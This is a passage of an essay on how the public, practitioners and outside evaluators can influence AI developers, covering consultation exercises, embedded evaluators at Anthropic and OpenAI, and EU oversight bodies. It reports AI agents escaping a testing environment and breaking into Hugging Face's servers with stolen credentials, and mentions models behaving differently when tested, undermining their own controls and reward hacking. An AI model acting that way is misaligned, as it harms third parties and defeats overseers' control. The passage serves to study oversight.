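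### When more control is the wrong aim

Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* disputes the ladder's implication that higher rungs are better. It argues that simply informing people is sometimes essential and that citizen control is sometimes entirely the wrong way to make a decision. Delib sells consultation tools, so it has an interest in defending the middle rungs, but its argument has merit. For example, a patient may want to know that software helped to read her scan without wanting to help choose the software.

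Arnstein's evidence includes a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver thought residents needed lessons in how to shop because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same stores gave credit and advice, and were often the only place nearby to cash a pay cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions. The residents had no veto, but what they knew changed the plan. Arnstein accepts that consultation can be a legitimate step, but she objects to offering nothing else, because then nobody has to take notice of the answers.

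Control also takes time. Some Model Cities residents were attending three to five meetings a week, which few nurses could manage on top of their shifts. Arnstein lists other arguments against community control: it may cost more, break up public services, empower opportunists, or leave residents in charge of a programme with too little money to succeed. She says these are "not to be taken lightly", but gives equal weight to the views of residents who had tried everything else.

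The ladder ranks people's power, with little reference to what they know. In a test of whether an AI model could help somebody make a virus, a public vote on the laboratory protocol would add nothing to a virologist's judgement. But the public has a much stronger claim to a say in how much pandemic risk is acceptable.

### Consulting Ghana's fishers

Ghana's small-scale fishers have taken part in many consultations with little visible effect. In 2026, MyJoyOnline published an account by a researcher who interviewed fishers along the coast. Landings of sardinella, a staple that Ghanaians call "the people's fish", fell from more than 120,000 tonnes in the late 1990s to under 20,000 in recent years. Fishers told the researcher that they could recognise spawning periods and track long-term changes in migration. Officials invite them to workshops, but one fisher complained that "most times, decisions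 have already been made". Most of those interviewed thought industrial operators had more influence.

This account is stronger evidence of how consultation feels to the people consulted than of what officials did with their answers, because it doesn't compare the rules before and after a workshop. People who lose an argument may also believe that it was settled in advance. But the complaint is easy to check. If an official draft from before the workshop matches the final rule, and nobody can explain why the fishers' objections failed, it is probably justified.

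The same account describes a consultation that did change a decision. When the government introduced a closed fishing season in 2018, fishers objected to the timing, and the government moved the season after further talks. The researcher reports that acceptance and compliance improved, but gives no figures. It is also unclear from the account whether officials learned something about the fish or just wanted less opposition. Fishers had influence either way, but officials used their knowledge only in the first case.

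According to the researcher, the fishers wanted officials to treat them as partners, but they were not asking for full control or for their knowledge to replace science.

### What AI developers have asked the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked outsiders how their models should behave. In all four of the exercises covered in the table, the company kept the right to decide what to do with the answers.

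| Exercise | Who took part | What they were asked | Who interpreted the answers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | To propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them | Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | A test model, and later one new principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | To rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | OpenAI's researchers and an AI model, followed by internal review | New wording on political content, and two requests not adopted |
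| Anthropic's user study, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How they use AI, and what they hope and fear from it | Anthropic | A general commitment to use such findings |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | Scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | How good character forms | Anthropic | An experiment with ethical reminders |

#### Collective Constitutional AI

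Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and the company uses these choices to train the main model. Anthropic's staff wrote the original constitution. Anthropic's paper *Collective Constitutional AI* says this highlighted the company's "outsized role" in choosing a model's values, and describes an attempt to let the public write a constitution.

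*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method Anthropic used with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. A survey company recruited adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and the researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and ideas that training could not put into effect.

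The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two chances. If 95 percent of one group agreed but only 50 percent of the other, the score was 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. That is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would fail even if a large majority of all participants agreed with it.

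*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as pointing towards more democratic AI, but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduces that problem for any bloc large enough to form one of the two groups, but not for a minority scattered across both.

The researchers also chose to stop at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to the grader, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may have made the resulting constitution less representative of what people wanted.

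The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so the results are stronger evidence that public input can produce a competent model than that the model did what the public asked.

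Participants had answered an invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", but the chatbot they shaped was a small research model. Their influence on Anthropic's products was narrower. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) says that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its commercial models, and credits the exercise as the source. This change is real and traceable, but it takes up one principle from a document with 95 ideas.

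#### OpenAI's collective alignment

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said the results would not bind the company, at least at first. Two years later it ran an exercise on its own Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. They ranked possible answers to prompts and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about them. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

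That figure is weak evidence of influence, since agreement gives a company no reason to change anything. It may also overstate support for the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which could partly explain its agreement with people.

Participants' influence is easier to judge where they disagreed with OpenAI. Researchers and an AI model proposed changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models could write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because it could be used to target voters individually on a large scale.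 Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

OpenAI defines a clarification as a change that participants want and that the Spec's principles already support. The political wording therefore corrected text that people could misread, while OpenAI did not adopt the two requests that would have allowed more than the existing rules. OpenAI may well have been right about political targeting. The exercise shows that the public could help the company express its policy, but gives little evidence that the public could change a policy the company wanted to keep.

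#### Anthropic's exercises in 2026

Anthropic's user study was about 80 times the size of its 2023 exercise, but its effect is harder to trace. The company invited users of Claude, its AI model, to describe their experience and hopes. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says many wanted more time for life outside work. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the company uses its research to change Claude's behaviour, but this describes the team's work in general and doesn't link any particular answer to a particular change. Because the participants already used Claude, the study is also a poor guide to what non-users think.

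The dialogues were much smaller and more specialised. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says only that they "might inform" Claude's constitution, training and evaluations, but it also traces one idea from a conversation to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before a consequential action, and versions of Claude with the tool built into their decisions misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

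Those scholars described how people manage to act well. Their contribution was closer to what the whaling captains offered than to a vote. One conversation with the right people produced an idea that Anthropic could test, but Anthropic still chose the subject, the guests and the experiment.

Anthropic similarly relied on selected advisers for Claude's present constitution. The acknowledgements by Askell, Carlsmith and Olah name 17 outside commenters, including a bishop, legal scholars and AI safety researchers, but mention no public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the *California Law Review*, objects that the constitution makes Anthropic the final judge, and that the document's thoroughness makes open political questions look settled. Better consultation would not answer that objection, because the essay disputes the company's authority to decide.

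### Preferences and knowledge of how systems fail

Surveys and votes mostly collect preferences, such as "The AI should be respectful." A statement like "This alarm misfires after a routine procedure" instead describes how a system fails, and its truth doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

A method that works well for the first kind of statement can discard the second. Suppose 5 percent of each group on Polis have worked with the alarm and agree that it misfires, while everyone else sensibly presses "pass". The statement's consensus score would be about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, far below the cut-off of 0.723. The claim that bowhead whales travel under the ice would have done just as badly in a 1977 vote of the American public.

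Moderation can remove such knowledge even earlier. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project excluded statements about what the product could do, because they were looking for values. That was reasonable for writing a constitution, but it also ruled out users' reports of faults. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, but only in response to prompts OpenAI had already thought of.

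The preferences people state can depend on what they think they can get. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted a safe place for small children to play. Most didn't know what else was on offer and assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. She suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. People asked about a chatbot's tone may likewise not realise they could ask for a slower release, or for a person to review its decisions. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge different proposals for regulation.

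A developer needs both people's preferences and their reports of failures, but should check them differently. For preferences, it should mainly check whether the sample represents the people affected and whether they understood the choice. One person's report of a failure may be enough to justify a test, and participatory benchmarking is better suited to testing such reports than a poll.

### Participation-washing and general-purpose models

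In 2020 the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, in which a company presents people's involvement as empowering even though they have no real say or work unrewarded. AI systems depend on huge numbers of people who label data or wrote the text models learn from. Huang and colleagues likewise separate inclusion from participation, because people whose writing is in the training data don't thereby get a say in how the model behaves.

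Consultation can have this effect without being dishonest. A research team may sincerely want public input while the staff who control releases ignore it. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can compare what the company tells the public about a consultation with what participants could change.

General-purpose models make participation harder even for a company that means well. Fishers discussing a closed season know which fish, coast and boats the rule covers, but people discussing a chatbot's principles can't foresee all its uses, from homework to medical records. The computer scientist Harini Suresh and colleagues argued in 2024 that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose, and that participation has a better chance in a particular field or application.

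Participants in Collective Constitutional AI approved principles one at a time, and nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model. Hospital staff could argue about a specific conflict, such as whether a sepsis alarm should catch more cases if that means more false alarms, and they would know what each choice meant for their patients.

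Technical difficulty also keeps outsiders dependent on the developer. Anthropic says that even its own team might not have managed the training without help from the method's inventors. A community that wrote its own constitution would still need the company to train a model on it, and would have trouble checking the result.

### The developers' case

Developers have good arguments for consulting the public without promising to obey it. OpenAI points out that participants judged individual answers and didn't have to consider effects that appear only when millions of people use a model. Someone judging one harmless, well-written political message has no reason to think about the effect of ten million personalised ones. The participants, around a thousand people, also can't speak for the world and wouldn't be accountable if their decision caused harm.

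Written rules at least give outsiders something definite to criticise. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that Constitutional AI is easier to open to democratic oversight than older training methods, which relied on the choices of hired raters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, presents the Spec as a public reference that people can understand, criticise and help to improve. OpenAI also published the data from its 2025 exercise, so other researchers can look for objections the company overlooked.

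This is a good reason not to run a company by survey, but a weaker reason to let the company alone judge whether it has listened, because commercial pressure can affect that judgement too.

### Observable tests of influence

An outsider can learn a lot about participants' influence by checking whether they set the agenda, whether anyone can trace their input to a decision, whether the organiser explains why it rejects input, and whether participants can stop or delay a release. These checks are more informative than the number of people consulted or how satisfied they were.

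**Agenda.** The first list of questions and the changes made to it show whether participants influenced the agenda. Alaska's beluga hunters helped decide what scientists would study, and Philadelphia's residents could draw up their own plans. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could add statements, within limits the organisers set. None of the AI exercises in the table invited people to discuss whether a model should be released.

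**Traceability.** An auditor should pick contributions at random and check whether each led to a change, was refused or has no traceable outcome, because an organiser can advertise a single suggestion that it adopted. This only works if someone keeps dated drafts and records who proposed what. The auditor should also ask whether the organiser would have made the change anyway. Governments might have done much of what the caribou board recommended without its advice. A low adoption rate doesn't prove tokenism, since some suggestions are bad or impossible.

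**Explained refusals.** OpenAI does fairly well here, because it gave a specific reason for refusing tailored political content, and a critic can dispute it. But it did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they could not answer or say that it had misunderstood them. The court in the *Makivik* case required a minister to give the wildlife board her real reasons while the board could still respond. An explanation given only after a release can help the next consultation, but it comes too late to help the current one.

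**Power to stop or delay.** This is the most demanding test, and none of the exercises in the table passes it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a much stronger body, a citizens' assembly that could slow the technology's development. It would be representative of humanity and independent of both AI companies and governments. The hardest part of the proposal is getting the companies or governments to accept the assembly's decisions.

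Influence doesn't always require a veto. Ghana's government moved its closed fishing season, and the Northwest Territories changed which forest fires it fought, even though the fishers and hunters could only advise. But those changes depended on officials being willing to listen. A power to delay matters most when officials are unwilling, for instance when a competitor has just released a better model and a practitioner reports a fault that would take a month to investigate.

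A formal right to object is also of little use to people who can't examine what they are approving. Philadelphia's residents could challenge the city's plans partly because they had money to hire their own planners. A panel with the right to delay an AI model would need its own engineers and access to the model, or it would have to take the developer's word that the fault was harmless.

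## Who holds authority in AI oversight today?

AI developers still hold most of the authority over their own systems. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to a narrower arrangement, but both companies can remove confidential evidence from what the evaluators publish. In the European Union, a public authority can order a developer to withdraw a model. Practitioners and communities mostly have an advisory role, and their strongest control comes from contracts and licences.

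"Oversight" can mean any of four powers: seeing inside a company or system, speaking publicly about it, demanding reasons for a decision, or stopping or changing the system. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, have gained a good deal of power to see inside companies or systems but none to stop or change the systems.

| Who | See inside | Speak publicly | Demand reasons | Stop or change a system |
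|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Yes, after redactions | Only while Anthropic allows it | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, after redactions | Can ask OpenAI to confirm what staff say | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests, for six weeks | Yes, but only about released models | Can take disputes over access to a board committee | No |
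| EU advisory forum | No | Yes, in a yearly report | No | No |
| EU scientific panel | Through the European Commission | Sends alerts to the Commission | Can ask the Commission to request information | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | No | Yes, in a yearly report | No | No |
| Writers Guild of America | Studios must disclose AI-written material they give to writers | Yes | Regular meetings, and arbitration | Can limit AI in its members' work |
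| Te Hiku Media | Its own recordings and models | Yes | Can ask what an applicant wants the data for | Can refuse its data |

### Why put evaluators inside a company?

Until recently, an outside evaluator usually received a model shortly before its release, tested it and wrote a report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses the company's internal use of the model, which may begin long before release and during which some of the worst accidents could happen. The danger also depends on the company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

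The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

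Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun work. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own understanding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has desks, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors.

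METR soon found a gap of that kind. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential report.

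That speed-up is less than twofold, so the public wording was defensible, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2 percent. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because the speed-up is one sign of how close AI is to improving itself without much human help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

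Makivik had to sue to see the doubts that Canadian officials had not disclosed, whereas Anthropic voluntarily shared its doubts with METR and let METR describe them.

In this example, however, a right to demand documents would have been enough, without evaluators in the building, because the doubts were already on paper. The better argument for continuing presence is that documents can be hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. Someone who ran an experiment may know why its result looks odd, but may not think to mention it until an evaluator asks the right question during several weeks of discussion.

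Staff can also tell an evaluator what to ask about. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says of interviews with employees, "They help you find your blind spots." For example, a company's documents may show that a monitor covers every internal use of a model, but an engineer may know that it raises so many false alarms that her team has stopped reading them. She may not consider this a secret, or even a safety problem, so she is unlikely to report it through a whistleblower line.

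### What the companies can withhold

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR has the right to say that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depend on it. Its report includes a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

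According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to leave out confidential details that would help its competitors move faster. This is a serious reason, because METR was assessing whether AI development was becoming dangerously fast, and a published account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement and can't check whether another evaluator would have reached the same conclusion.

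OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay can give OpenAI time to fix a security hole before anyone reads about it, but a finding that arrives after a release can no longer affect that release.

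Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

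The rules on talking to staff most restrict access to uncodified knowledge. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, NPR reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

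The Ruby Range sheep committee applied a similar rule when it refused to rely on elders' accounts that nobody could verify. Such a rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. But OpenAI, the company under assessment, is one of the two possible sources of confirmation, and it also controls the access Apollo would need to confirm a claim itself. An engineer's sense that a training run is going wrong would be especially hard to publish, because there may be no document that either side could use to confirm it, though it could still help Apollo decide where to look.

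Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what was intended. They can read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs and, for a few models, the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model produces before answering. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

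Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although accidents during internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those results. The committee can therefore act on the unpublished results, but outsiders won't know which ones it chooses to ignore.

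METR has more freedom in its assignment at OpenAI. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role is a lot like contract work.

Critics told NPR that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Von Arx, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo without definitive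 answers to its main questions.

The short visits are also a weakness. Alaska's beluga hunters had years to learn which scientists to trust. Six weeks is enough time to read many transcripts but not to build that kind of trust. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but still have details to settle.

### Guests or examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits the team's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to act as a check. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to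 employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

Gyges wrote before the team started, and METR has since published conclusions less comfortable than Anthropic's own, so an invited evaluator can evidently be candid. But the objection about authority still stands, because METR has suffered no consequences for its candour so far and nobody knows what would happen if a report threatened an important release. The social ties are harder to judge, since friendships with staff might soften a report but also help evaluators understand what staff are telling them.

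EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help such evaluators get paid, get access and stay independent. Public money could make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill, though Transluce already refuses payment from OpenAI for its pilot. A legal right of access would do more, because evaluators would keep it even if they fell out with the company.

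### The dismissals at OpenAI

Informal contact between staff and evaluators became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

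The researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, including METR, that were investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, without giving details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

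OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while trying to do good. But the dismissals can affect evaluators' work even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell what is safe to say to METR, and the cautious ones will probably say less. OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help a little because the people on it know they have permission to talk, but employees who aren't on it have more reason to keep quiet.

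### Seats on public bodies

Article 67 of the EU's AI Act sets up an advisory forum, one of two expert bodies the Act provides for. The forum gives technical advice to the European Commission and to the board of member states' representatives. The Commission appoints the forum's members from industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia, and has to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards organisations.

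A nurses' union or a patients' group could qualify as civil society, but forum members need "recognised expertise in the field of AI", which favours organisations that already work on AI policy over those whose members know what happens on a ward. The forum can issue opinions and publishes a report each year, but Article 67 does not require the Commission to answer its opinions. The Nunavik wildlife board has more power because a minister must give it written reasons.

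Article 68 of the EU AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts, whom the Commission selects for up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must be independent of the companies that provide AI systems, which excludes engineers at AI laboratories, whose employers the panel may have to investigate. The expertise requirement probably excludes most nurses and teachers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

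The Commission may then demand documents and obtain access to the model to test it. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Of the bodies in the table, only the Commission has all four powers, but an alert doesn't oblige it to use any of them. The panel is like a fisheries science committee that can warn a minister about a falling stock but can't make the minister act.

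Ordinary users have a separate route under Article 85, which lets anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act complain to a national authority. A nurse therefore has the right to be heard without a seat on an oversight body. However, her complaint has to allege a breach of the law, and a sepsis alarm that misfires every night is not necessarily a breach.

The United Nations also has a scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or companies. The selection criteria include expertise in AI and related fields, and a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

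This panel reviews existing research and produces a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. It has no power to inspect companies or make them answer its questions. Its members can come from countries without a large AI developer, which widens the range of experience it draws on. But because the panel works from research, it will usually learn what practitioners know only after somebody has studied and published it.

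In the United States, binding federal powers over advanced AI are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three bills as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

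The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, an arrangement much closer to the bank examiners that Anthropic mentions. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

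If Congress passed the draft, a company could no longer end an evaluator's access by withdrawing an invitation. But that wouldn't guarantee that practitioners' knowledge counted. In Newfoundland, the minister's full legal authority over the cod catch didn't make him act on inshore fishers' reports. Federal evaluators who spent all their time at an AI company might come to understand its engineers well but never meet anyone who uses the product in a hospital.

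The White House is relying on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed an accord in September pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

### Terms that workers and communities can enforce

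Hollywood's writers have more control over AI in their own work than most practitioners do. The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike covers how studios may use the technology:

- A studio can't treat AI output as a writer's work or as source material, so it can't use AI to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
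- A studio can't require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- Each studio must meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how it uses and plans to use AI.

The union can take a studio to arbitration for breaking these terms. Writers also voted on the contract, and 99 percent of those who voted approved it. They didn't first have to prove to a panel of experts that AI writes bad scripts. Their authority came from the studios' need for scripts and, like that of the treaty tribes in Washington State, didn't depend on anyone accepting their knowledge as evidence.

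The terms bind studios, though, not the companies that build AI models. Writers can't use them to delay a model's release, and the two sides left open whether studios may use writers' past scripts to train AI. The 2023 contract also ran only until May 2026, so writers have to defend such terms at every negotiation. Workers who are easier to replace or have no union would find it hard to win them.

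A community can get similar control by owning something that developers want. Te Hiku Media, a Māori language organisation, shares its recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. According to *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Ma and Shelby, 2022), the licence's central condition is that any benefits from a community's data flow back to the source of that data. An ordinary open licence would let a company train a commercial product on the recordings and sell it to the people who made the recordings.

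Because Te Hiku holds the recordings, it can turn down an applicant before any model exists, much earlier than evaluators or consultations usually get involved. Fluent speakers also keep their say over what counts as good Māori without having to write their standards into a rubric. But the licence does not bind a developer that collects Māori speech elsewhere. Te Hiku also can't act on a breach until it discovers one, which is difficult when a company keeps its training data secret.

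Rakova and colleagues want to extend such terms to people who use or live with AI systems. They propose that companies and communities draft a service agreement together, to replace the usual terms of service that users accept without reading. It would include veto power, tools for checking that the company complies, and mediation when something goes wrong. Their example is an imaginary forestry company whose agreement requires it to retire a model in certain cases, for instance if the local ecosystem has changed and the model's results have become biased. Local communities would have to approve any change to the agreement. The proposal doesn't explain why a company with plenty of customers would sign.

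## How could an AI oversight body use uncodified knowledge?

An AI oversight body can use practitioners' knowledge by checking their claims against records where possible, publishing the warnings it can't test, and giving the real reasons for its decisions while people can still respond. Fisheries and wildlife agencies have tried most of the steps this requires, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on an AI system.

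This fictional case, including its numbers, illustrates how an oversight body could use uncodified knowledge. A health regulator is reviewing a triage assistant, software that helps emergency nurses decide how soon a doctor should see each patient. Four hospitals use it for 120,000 patients a year. On the developer's benchmark of 2,000 cases, its urgency ratings matched those of a panel of doctors 94 percent of the time. But nurses complain that it rates some seriously ill older patients as non-urgent.

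### Keeping kinds of knowledge side by side

The regulator could turn the nurses' reports into numbers and add them to the benchmark results. Conservation researchers have developed ways to avoid this, mainly for Indigenous knowledge. One is the multiple evidence base approach, which Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014) set out in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance*. When they wrote it, they had in mind IPBES, an intergovernmental panel that reviews evidence on biodiversity.

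Participants first agree on the question. Each group then contributes its evidence and assesses it mainly by its own standards. Finally, everyone examines the results together and notes where the accounts agree, complement each other or conflict. The alternative, which Tengö and colleagues call integration, is to accept a claim from one body of knowledge only after it has passed the tests of another.

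In one of Tengö and colleagues' examples, from South Africa's Eastern Cape, local experts explained in detail how the causes of changing land use interacted, while scientists could study processes that are hard to see on the ground, such as the effect of atmospheric change on vegetation. But Tengö and colleagues picked clear examples of the approach, so these can't show how often it works. The examples also contain little conflict. In a study of fish in British Columbia, the knowledge of fishers, managers and scientists never clashed. Where accounts do clash, the advice is to leave the contradiction visible, which is honest but gives an official no guidance on what to do.

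Judging knowledge by its own standards also matters more for some claims than for others. If a nurse says that a drug hides the signs of illness, her own profession would expect somebody to check patients' records. Tengö and colleagues accept that outside tests can be respectful, and cite laboratory trials of traditional fishing poisons for use against invasive fish. But records can't settle what counts as good care, so nurses' own standards deserve more weight there. *How is who* points out that public health researchers have a similar tradition of working with the people they study, so the idea isn't foreign to medicine.

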